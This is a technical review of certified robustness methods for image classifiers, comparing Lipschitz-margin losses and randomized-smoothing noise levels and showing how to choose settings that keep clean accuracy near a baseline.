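The slack affects clean accuracy by changing the relative size of each image's gradient. With p = 0.15, the loss gradient with respect to an image's distance is about 6 times as large for the image misclassified by 0.05 as for the image at 0.30. With p = 0.001, it is about 1,000 times as large. Lowering the slack therefore concentrates training on errors and near-errors, while raising it uses more of the network's capacity to widen margins that are already sufficient.

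Losch and colleagues raised the slack parameter p from 0.01 to 0.8 on CIFAR-10 while keeping the training radius at 0.15. Clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (0.141) peaked at 61.9% when p was 0.4. Raising p further lowered both accuracies.

Low slack works best when the network can separate the classes. On the two-moons dataset, CLL reached 100% certified accuracy at the true margin with the slack parameter p set to 10⁻¹². With p = 0.25, it behaved much like GloRo and left training points inside the margin.

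### Training radius and slack on TinyImageNet

Losch and colleagues trained one architecture on TinyImageNet with all 25 combinations of five training radii and five values of p to see how the two settings interact. The table covers three of the five values of p. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255 and 108/255, in per cent.

| Training radius | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
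|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44.2 / 21.8 / 4.2 | 45.4 / 20.0 / 3.4 | 45.3 / 18.5 / 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 42.0 / 25.1 / 7.9 | 43.0 / 23.4 / 6.7 | 43.9 / 21.7 / 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 37.1 / 25.7 / 12.0 | 39.7 / 25.9 / 10.7 | 40.7 / 24.8 / 9.4 |
| 0.75 | 34.5 / 26.0 / 13.7 | 36.4 / 25.6 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 25.5 / 11.1 |
| 1.0 | 32.1 / 25.2 / 14.5 | 35.1 / 25.7 / 13.2 | 37.2 / 25.9 / 12.0 |

The best training radius depends on the test radius. With p = 0.05, raising the training radius from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 9.9 points. Certified accuracy at 36/255 is practically the same at both training radii, but at 108/255 it almost doubles. A training radius far above 36/255 is therefore a poor choice for someone who only needs certificates at 36/255, unless a smaller p compensates for the larger radius.

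The width σ accounts for most of the variation in the table. Calculated with p/2, σ is 0.136 for a radius of 0.5 with p = 0.05, and 0.132 for a radius of 1.0 with p = 0.001. No accuracy differs by more than 0.2 points between these two cells, even though the second has twice the training radius and one-fiftieth of the slack. When the 15 cells are ranked by width, clean accuracy falls as the width grows, apart from three swaps between neighbours. The radius also has some effect of its own. The cells at 0.25 with p = 0.05 and at 0.5 with p = 0.001 have similar widths, but the second has 1.3 points less clean accuracy and 1.5 points more certified accuracy at 108/255.

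Losch and colleagues take one pair of settings as a sign that a larger margin with less slack can be better overall. Moving from a radius of 0.5 with p = 0.05 to a radius of 0.75 with p = 0.005 raised clean accuracy from 37.1% to 37.5% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 25.7% to 26.0%, with no change at 108/255. But each result comes from one training run, and repeated runs of this architecture had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points on these measures. The two widths are also close, at 0.136 and 0.125, so one would expect similar results.

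### Why the published values of p differ so much

For their main results, Losch and colleagues adjusted ε and p until CLL matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of each baseline, then compared certified accuracies. The baselines are other Lipschitz methods, not ordinarily trained networks. The table lists the settings in order of training radius and gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at radii 36/255 and 108/255. The widths come from the reported constants. The networks range from seven layers (4C3F) to 85 (XL). SOC, CPL, SLL and Sandwich are ways of building layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

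| Dataset and CLL network | Training radius | p | Width | Baseline | CLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, LipConv-20 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.086 | SOC: 31.7 / 21.0 / 7.5 | 32.6 / 26.0 / 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.086 | GloRo: 77.4 / 59.6 / 24.8 | 77.3 / 61.4 / 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, XL | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.085 | CPL: 78.5 / 64.4 / 33.0 | 78.8 / 65.9 / 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, LipConv-20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.068 | SOC: 76.3 / 62.6 / 36.0 | 77.4 / 64.2 / 36.7 |
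| TinyImageNet, 8C2F | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.094 | GloRo: 39.5 / 23.9 / 9.0 | 39.8 / 25.9 / 10.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 8C2F | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.23 | Sandwich: 33.4 / 24.7 / 13.4 | 33.5 / 25.3 / 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, XL | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.13 | CPL: 47.8 / 33.4 / 12.6 | 47.9 / 36.3 / 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10, XL | 1.0 | 0.00005 | 0.094 | SLL: 73.3 / 65.8 / 51.3 | 73.0 / 65.5 / 51.0 |

The values of p span a factor of 6,000, but the widths span a factor of only 3.4. Losch and colleagues don't explicitly explain the spread in p, but the formula accounts for most of it. The width is proportional to the training radius and depends on p only through a logarithm, so a larger radius needs a far smaller p to keep the same width. For example, raising the radius from 0.15 to 1.0 while keeping the width at 0.086 would require lowering p from 0.15 to about 0.00001. A value of p copied from another architecture is therefore uninformative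 without the training radius used with it. Similarly, SABR's training radius is of little use without τ.

The remaining differences in width reflect the datasets, the architectures and the clean accuracy that CLL had to match. For example, between the two TinyImageNet settings for 8C2F, Losch and colleagues more than doubled the width to match the less accurate Sandwich baseline. This change lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 3.1 points.

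The clean accuracies matched closely but not exactly. For 4C3F, the main results list a clean accuracy of 77.6%, but the nine individual runs average 77.3%, just below GloRo's 77.4%. These differences are too small to explain the 1.8-point gain at 36/255.

CLL did not outperform SLL on CIFAR-10, but these figures should be treated with some caution. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports a fault in the public SLL code that broke the Lipschitz bound. Later comparisons list lower certified accuracies for SLL, such as 47.1% instead of 51.3% at 108/255. The certificates are invalid if K is not a true upper bound, regardless of how well the loss is tuned.

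### Temperature and offset in 1-Lipschitz networks

When a network's architecture fixes K at 1, training can't rescale the scores to cancel a change in temperature, so an ordinary loss offers the control that CLL provides in other networks. Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that the loss's hyperparameters are crucial to the balance between accuracy and robustness in such networks.

In a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, the margin is at most √2 times the distance to the decision boundary, so an image 36/255 from the boundary has a margin of at most 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is only 1.4 times as large for an image with a margin of −0.2 as for one with a margin of 0.4. At a temperature of 0.05, it is about 2,900 times as large. A high temperature therefore widens margins across the dataset, while a low one concentrates training on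 errors, as low slack does in CLL.

The margin offset, a fixed amount that the loss subtracts from the correct class's score, acts as a training radius. In a 1-Lipschitz network, an offset of ξ corresponds to a radius of ξ/√2, so training with an offset of 0.2 targets certification at about 36/255. The loss that accompanied the AOL architecture in 2022 already had a temperature and an offset, and the SLL network used it too. Losch and colleagues describe CLL as a generalisation of this loss to networks whose K changes during training, which would explain why CLL added nothing to SLL.

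They also varied the offset in CLL separately from the radius that sets the width. On CIFAR-10, increasing the offset from 0.15 to 0.2 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.6 points, to 62.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, to 76.2%, which is a poor trade when the goal is to preserve clean accuracy.

Certificate regularisation is a third control. It subtracts γ times the margin from the loss of every correctly classified image, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, without limit. It had little effect on a ten-layer SOC network trained on TinyImageNet. As γ rose from 0.05 to 0.4, clean accuracy stayed between 32.0% and 32.2% and certified accuracy between 21.1% and 21.5%.

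### Logit annealing

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a Lipschitz network lacks the capacity to give every image a wide margin. Their loss therefore stops rewarding margins that are already wide:

    loss  =  −T · (1 − q)^β · log(q)

Here T is the temperature and q is the probability of the correct class after the loss has subtracted the offset and divided the scores by T. The factor (1 − q)^β is the annealing term. With β = 2, for example, an image with q = 0.5 has 6.6 times the loss of one with q = 0.9 under plain cross-entropy, and 164 times under logit annealing. The annealing exponent thus shifts weight away from the easiest images, as a lower temperature or a smaller p would.

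Lai and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that bounds how far a network with Lipschitz constant L can reduce a loss that requires a margin τ. The bound depends on L and τ only through the ratio L/τ, so a small L does not restrict the network if the required margin shrinks in proportion. For images the bound is also very loose, because it multiplies that ratio by the average length of the input vectors. The measurements are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation added and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation produced the widest spread of radii, which fits the view that it gives easy images more margin than they need.

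The effect on accuracy depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, logit annealing raised the clean accuracy of Lai and colleagues' BRONet from 48.8% to 49.3%, and its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6%. On CIFAR-10, the medium-sized BRONet gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, but lost 2.0 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. Logit annealing therefore mostly traded robustness at the larger radius for clean accuracy and robustness at the smaller one on CIFAR-10.

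### Training radii and results since 2023

Hu, Leino and colleagues trained with a maximum radius of 108/255, up from 72/255 in the earlier version of their network. They raised it to report certified accuracy at 108/255, while the earlier work had reported it only at 36/255. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.1% to 87.0%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 70.0% to 78.1%. The larger radius probably didn't cause these gains, though no experiment isolates its effect. The network also gained large dense layers and better synthetic training images, and changes like these account for all 8.1 points of the certified gain in the breakdown of the improvement.

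Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, set the maximum training radius at 1.5 times the test radius on ImageNet and trained separate networks for two test radii. With two billion parameters, the network for a radius of 36/255 had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. The network for a radius of 1, which is about seven times as large a radius, had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. Clean accuracy was thus 16 points lower with the larger radius, although other hyperparameters also differed.

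LipNeXt can be large because it keeps weights orthogonal with less computation. Earlier networks computed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly with an approximate rotation and removes the accumulated error once per epoch. It also shifts some channels by one pixel instead of using convolutions, which take a lot of computation to make orthogonal. The table compares networks on CIFAR-10.

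| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| XL with CPL layers and CLL (2023) | no | 78.8% | 65.9% | 51.6% | 38.1% |
| BRONet with logit annealing (2025) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters (2026) | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters (2026) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
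| Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 53.5% |
| BRONet with logit annealing (2025) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters (2026) | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without synthetic images, the 2022 AOL network still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is at least ten points below that of the recent networks. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times wider raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. With enough data, extra capacity can improve both accuracies, whereas changing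 the slack or the radius mostly raises one and lowers the other.

The largest LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% lies between the 91.27% and 93.81% that ordinary training reached with other networks, but those networks were trained without synthetic images. The smallest test radius in the table is also only about a third of the ℓ2 length of a 2/255 shift in every colour value. A radius of 108/255 almost equals that length, so the last column is the one to compare with interval-based results at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. In that column, the smaller LipNeXt has 81.5% clean accuracy and 45.9% certified accuracy without synthetic images, while one of the tuned SABR networks had 81.96% and 64.11% at 2/255. Lipschitz networks keep clean accuracy high at small ℓ2 radii, but they are not yet a substitute for interval-based training when the specification is an ℓ∞ ball.

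## How is the noise level chosen in randomized smoothing?

The main setting in randomized smoothing is the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian noise. A sensible starting value is about half the test radius. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 CIFAR-10 results, raising σ from there to the next level increased certified accuracy by at most one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 19 points.

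### From a vote to a radius

In practice the certifier treats all the other classes as a single rival, so the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A. The radius formula then becomes

    R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Suppose an adversary shifts the image by δ. The noise now spreads around a point ‖δ‖ away, and some of the votes change. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all networks with the same p_A, the one that loses the most votes is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary normal distribution, so the boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image. After the shift, the probability of the top class is

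    Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The worst-case network's vote share for the original class is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other network with the same p_A keeps at least as many votes. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the bound depends only on p_A, σ and the radius, not on the architecture or the image.

Treating all the rival classes as one reduces the certified radius when the votes are scattered. If the top class gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 20%, the one-sided formula gives no certified radius, while the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.36σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the two-class formula is more accurate, especially at high noise, where the votes spread over more classes.

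### The limit set by sampling

The standard procedure, CERTIFY, first runs 100 noisy copies of the image through the network to guess the top class. It then draws 100,000 new copies, counts how many the network assigns to that class, and computes a lower limit on p_A that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001. Reusing the first copies would bias the count towards the guessed class. If the lower limit is one half or less, CERTIFY abstains.

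The provable radius depends heavily on the number of samples. If 99% of the copies vote for the top class, the provable radius is about 1.35σ with 100 samples and 2.29σ with 100,000. Even when all n copies agree, the lower limit on p_A is α^(1/n). For 100,000 samples that is 0.99993, so the largest provable radius is about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 3.8 at σ = 1. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 samples and 5σ about 24 million, so raising σ is the only practical way to certify a radius beyond this limit.

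The number of noisy copies sampled per prediction also affects clean accuracy, because a smoothed classifier can abstain on an unmodified image. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier got 65% of images right and abstained on 12% with 100 copies per prediction. With 10,000 copies, it got 69% right and abstained on 1%, but each prediction took 15 seconds instead of 0.15.

### Why more noise costs clean accuracy

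For a two-class linear classifier, the noise level doesn't affect the certified radius. An image at distance d from the boundary has p_A = Φ(d/σ), so the formula gives a radius of d for every σ. The noise level matters for neural networks because their decision regions are more complicated.

Suppose each input is a single number, and the network assigns class A everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it assigns class B. The table shows how smoothing affects inputs at 0 and 0.5, using exact probabilities.

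| σ | Input at 0: probability of A | Input at 0: certified radius | Input at 0.5: probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.903 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.930 | 1.47 | 0.08 |

For the unsmoothed network, a pocket of class B begins 0.4 away from the input at 0. With σ = 1, most noisy copies of the input land outside the pocket, and the certified radius grows to 1.47. The same smoothing also means that points inside the pocket are no longer classified as B. This removes an adversarial example if the pocket is a mistake of the network, but if real images of class B lie there, they are misclassified and clean accuracy falls.

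More noise increases the certified radius only up to a point. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average certified radius peaked at a σ between 0.5 and 1.0 and then fell, because bounded decision regions shrink under smoothing and eventually vanish.

Noise also destroys information in the image. On CIFAR-10, a noise vector with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, far more than 0.95, the largest radius that this noise level can certify. Training on clean images does not prepare a network for such noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained with the same noise level they used for certification. Training with a different level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise lowered it more than too much.

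A σ that works well for one image size may not suit another. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so an image with twice the height and width tolerates twice the σ, and the certified radius doubles as well. ImageNet classifiers can therefore work with noise levels that are too high for CIFAR-10 images.

### Accuracies at fixed noise levels

Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at four noise levels. The table gives their 2019 results in per cent.

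| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. The best entries in each column are 83% clean accuracy and 61%, 43% and 14% certified accuracy at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5. These values, or a curve drawn through them, form an upper envelope over several models, and no single model achieves all of these results. The model that certifies 14% of images at 1.5 has 47% clean accuracy.

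Choosing the best σ for each radius is also a poor rule for preserving clean accuracy. At a test radius of 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases certified accuracy by one point but lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. At 1.0, the models with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 certify the same share of images, but the σ = 0.5 model has 19 points more clean accuracy. Setting σ well below half the test radius loses more certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.75, σ = 0.25 certifies 7 points fewer than σ = 0.5, although it keeps 11 points more clean accuracy.

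On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. In the full results, the best setting for a radius of 2.0 is σ = 1.0, with 19% certified and 44% clean accuracy. The summary table at the front of the paper mistakenly lists σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy for this radius, since σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.9.

Later models remove the noise with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier processes the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested such a model on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per image, which lowers the largest radius that can be certified to 3.2σ. The model had higher clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 than at σ = 0.5 (86.61% vs. 73.49%), and higher certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 (57.02% vs. 49.46%). Likewise, σ = 0.5 beat σ = 1.0 on both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0.

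### SmoothAdv and the attack radius

Two models with the same σ can still have different trade-offs, because the training method affects p_A. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which adds an attack to training with noise. The attack searches within an ℓ2 radius ε of the image for the point where the smoothed classifier does worst. Training then uses noisy copies of that point.

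For each image, SmoothAdv draws m noise vectors and keeps them fixed while the attack takes up to ten steps. At each step it averages the network's probabilities over the m noisy copies, then takes the logarithm of the average. Averaging the copies' losses instead would optimize the wrong objective. For example, if an attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 on one copy but raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 on another, the average loss rises from 1.20 to 3.46. The average probability stays close to 0.5, so the smoothed classifier is barely closer to an error.

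For a given σ, Salman and colleagues found that raising the attack radius ε lowered certified accuracy at small radii and increased it at large ones. Using more noise samples in training tended to raise certified accuracy. Adversarial training that attacked the base network instead of the smoothed classifier gave noticeably worse certificates at all radii. CERTIFY still computes the certificate, without using the attack.

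Salman and colleagues searched four values each of σ, ε and m, along with two attacks and five step counts. Compared with Cohen and colleagues' results, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 61% to 73% at a radius of 0.25, from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. These figures again take the best model at each radius, here across values of ε as well as σ. Salman and colleagues also plotted one representative model per noise level, which better reflects what a user would get. In that plot, SmoothAdv sometimes lowered clean accuracy slightly at the same σ.

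One of Salman and colleagues' results can be compared directly with interval-based training. On CIFAR-10, a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ shift of 2/255. Their best model at this radius had 86.2% clean and 68.2% certified accuracy, about 7 and 3 percentage points above Melis and colleagues' student network. The comparison is uneven because Salman and colleagues chose among models that included some with extra training data, and their certificates are probabilistic and require thousands of forward passes. The advantage also disappears at 8/255. Even with extra data, none of their models certified more than about 25% of images at the corresponding ℓ2 radius of about 1.75, compared with about 35% for interval-based methods.

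### MACER and the average certified radius

*MACER* (2020) trains the model to increase its certified radius directly. The radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), is a smooth function of p_A, so gradient descent can increase it without adversarial attacks. MACER adds to the classification loss a term that rewards larger radii, and the weight on this term sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, MACER had 68% clean accuracy and 57% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 67% and 49% for Cohen and colleagues' model. Training took 118 hours on ImageNet and 62 hours on CIFAR-10 at the same σ.

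*MACER* also compares models by average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For its SmoothAdv baseline, the paper used the released model with the largest ACR at each σ. This avoids an envelope over ε, but the selection doesn't consider clean accuracy separately.

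Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using ACR, mainly because images the network already classifies confidently dominate the average. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts an image's certified radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. This adds as much to the average as raising another image's p_A from 0 to 0.76, which would turn an error into a correct prediction. An image with p_A below one half contributes nothing, so small improvements that leave it below one half don't change the average.

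They illustrate the problem with two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset at σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, so its clean accuracy is 50%. The other classifies every image correctly, with p_A = 0.9, so its clean accuracy is 100%. The table gives the two classifiers' ACR for different numbers of samples.

| Samples per image | Always the same class | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
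| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the number of samples grows, the order of the two classifiers changes twice, and beyond 200 samples the useless one always has the higher average certified radius (ACR). With 100,000 samples, its ACR is 1.9, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28.

Real training methods show the same bias. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared plain Gaussian-noise training with newer methods, including SmoothAdv. The newer methods had more images with p_A close to 1 but also more with p_A close to 0. Plain training therefore had the highest clean accuracy at a given σ, and the others overtook it only at larger radii. Under plain training at σ = 0.5, gradients from easy images (p_A above one half) were on average 0.45 times as large as those from hard images. Under CAT-RS, the method with the highest ACR, they were 4.28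 times as large.

The ratio doesn't follow ACR exactly across the five methods Sun and colleagues compared, so the gradients alone are not conclusive. Their second experiment is more persuasive. They modified plain noise training to drop the hard images partway through, sample the easy ones more often and pick noise that made the easy ones harder. This gave the highest ACR reported on CIFAR-10 at the time, even though the training neglected the hard images. They also surveyed 13 smoothing papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that seven claimed the best results based on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

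They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set instead. At a fixed σ, readers can use it to compute the certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of samples. They can also read off the clean accuracy, which is the share of images whose correct class has p_A above one half. The objection also applies in part to the averages used to evaluate ACERT, the interval-based method with a separate radius for each image, though all images share the same maximum radius, which keeps any one image from dominating the average.

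### Noise on the weights as well

In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) add Gaussian noise to the network's weights as well as to the image, and take the vote over both. They prove a bound on the error rate over the whole data distribution that holds even when an adversary perturbs each input within a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies to one image at a time.

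Both the error bound and the radius depend partly on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which Lipschitz methods multiply together. Jin and colleagues therefore add a penalty that makes the weight vectors within a layer less similar, which tends to lower the spectral norm. They report better certified robustness on a range of datasets with little extra training time. The theory gives no rule for choosing σ, and they use the same value for the weights and the inputs mainly for convenience.

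### A different noise level for each image

The σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between images, but choosing σ separately for each one invalidates the ordinary certificate. In the example with the pocket between 0.4 and 0.6, suppose a rule uses σ = 1 for the input at 0 and σ = 0.1 for the input at 0.5. According to the certificate at 0, the smoothed classifier predicts class A everywhere within 1.47. But at 0.5 it uses σ = 0.1 and predicts class B. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the general point that the original and the perturbed image must share the same noise distribution.

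*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample of this kind for a published method that tuned σ to each image. One repair is to store a ball around each certified image and give all later inputs in that ball the same class as the image. Predictions then depend on the order in which images arrive, and the classifier can't process them in parallel.

Sun, Mao and Vechev proved a guarantee under a simpler condition, that σ is constant within a distance R_σ of the image. If the ordinary certificate at that σ gives a radius R_c, the prediction is stable within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Their method, Dual RS, uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so an ordinary smoothing certificate for that classifier gives R_σ. The two certificates' failure probabilities add, so each is allowed half of the total 0.001. With 10,000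 samples, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ. Certification takes 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. All the models use diffusion denoising. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn. Unlike the fixed-noise models, Multiscale and Dual RS had extra fine-tuning.

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
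|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0.00 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 |
| Multiscale | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 |
| Dual RS | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 |

Dual RS certifies more images than Multiscale at every radius shown, but its clean accuracy is 6 percentage points lower. The abstract's improvements of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75 are relative and amount to about 6 points each.

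A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than Dual RS in every column except the last, where the sampling ceiling reduces its certified accuracy to zero. Fixed σ = 0.5 also does better on ImageNet, with 74.4% clean accuracy and 52.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, compared with 74.0% and 48.0% for Dual RS. Dual RS overtakes it only at a radius of 2.0. Choosing σ for each image is therefore useful when one model must provide certificates over a wide range of radii. For a single test radius, a well-chosen fixed σ keeps more clean accuracy and takes less computation to certify.

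## How can a setting be chosen to hold clean accuracy near a baseline?

Each of these methods has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, so choosing a setting means deciding how far clean accuracy may fall below the baseline. Fixing a minimum clean accuracy makes that decision explicit. The best setting is then the one with the highest certified accuracy among those that meet the minimum.

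### The selection procedure

1. Name the baseline and the test radius.
2. Decide how many points of clean accuracy the user can afford to lose. The baseline's clean accuracy minus this loss is the floor.
3. Set aside some of the training images as validation data. Train candidates on the rest, varying the training radius, the loss weights and the schedule together.
4. Measure each candidate's clean accuracy on the validation images and discard those below the floor.
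5. Verify the others at the test radius and keep the one with the highest certified accuracy.
6. Measure both accuracies of that network on the test images once, and report the result even if it misses the floor.

Applying the clean-accuracy floor before verification saves a lot of computation, because measuring clean accuracy takes one forward pass per image. For the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained for 2/255, complete verification took 47 seconds per image on average, or about 131 hours for 10,000 images. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total time by a factor of six and left most of the same settings on the Pareto front. An incomplete verifier is even faster, but at 2/255 it ranked the MTL-IBP settings poorly, so several top candidates should go through complete verification.

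The search can also take the floor into account. Kaulen and colleagues' optimiser predicts both accuracies from the settings tried so far, then picks the next setting by how much it is likely to extend the front while meeting a minimum for each accuracy. At 2/255, they required at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy. Raising the clean minimum to the floor would concentrate the search on settings the user could accept.

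The procedure also works for the other certificates. In the 2019 smoothing results at a test radius of 0.5, requiring at least 75% clean accuracy selects σ = 0.25 over σ = 0.5. Losch and colleagues used a similar rule in their study of the calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss, matching each baseline's clean accuracy before comparing certified accuracy.

### SABR or MTL-IBP at 2/255

Kaulen and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 networks show how much the choice depends on the floor. They tuned these networks on the test images, so the figures illustrate the rule but can't establish which method is better. The table uses the six SABR and MTL-IBP points given earlier. It adds two more from the same fronts, a SABR network with 80.15% clean and 64.44% certified accuracy and an MTL-IBP network with 79.95% clean and 63.99% certified accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

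| Floor | Best SABR network | Best MTL-IBP network | Lead in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 79.90 / 64.49 | 79.10 / 64.61 | MTL-IBP by 0.12 |
| 79.5% | 79.90 / 64.49 | 79.87 / 64.54 | MTL-IBP by 0.05 |
| 80.0% | 80.15 / 64.44 | 81.54 / 62.82 | SABR by 1.62 |
| 81.5% | 81.96 / 64.11 | 81.54 / 62.82 | SABR by 1.29 |
| 82.5% | 83.10 / 60.03 | none | SABR only |

A clean accuracy floor of 81.5% is 9.8 points below the 91.27% that ordinary training reaches, and SABR is clearly ahead at that floor. A floor of 79.5% is 0.6 points below the 80.11% of the MTL-IBP network that De Palma and colleagues originally published, and there the methods differ by only five images in 10,000.

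With the clean accuracy floor at 80%, SABR leads by 1.62 points only because two MTL-IBP networks fall short of it by 5 and 13 images. Kaulen and colleagues verified ten MTL-IBP settings at this radius but listed the accuracies of only four, and one of the other six may meet the floor and close the gap. The floor has to be chosen before seeing the results, because someone who chose it afterward could make either method look better.

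### Selecting by a single score

Earlier work usually maximised one number. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, while De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. Among the eight networks here, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy (64.61%) but the lowest clean accuracy (79.10%). SABR has the highest sum, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. It is an attractive network, but maximising the sum does not guarantee clean accuracy near a baseline.

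At 8/255, the sum of clean and certified accuracy can be higher for a network without certificates. The ordinarily trained network scores 91.27 if a verifier proves none of its predictions robust, while Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network scores 89.69.

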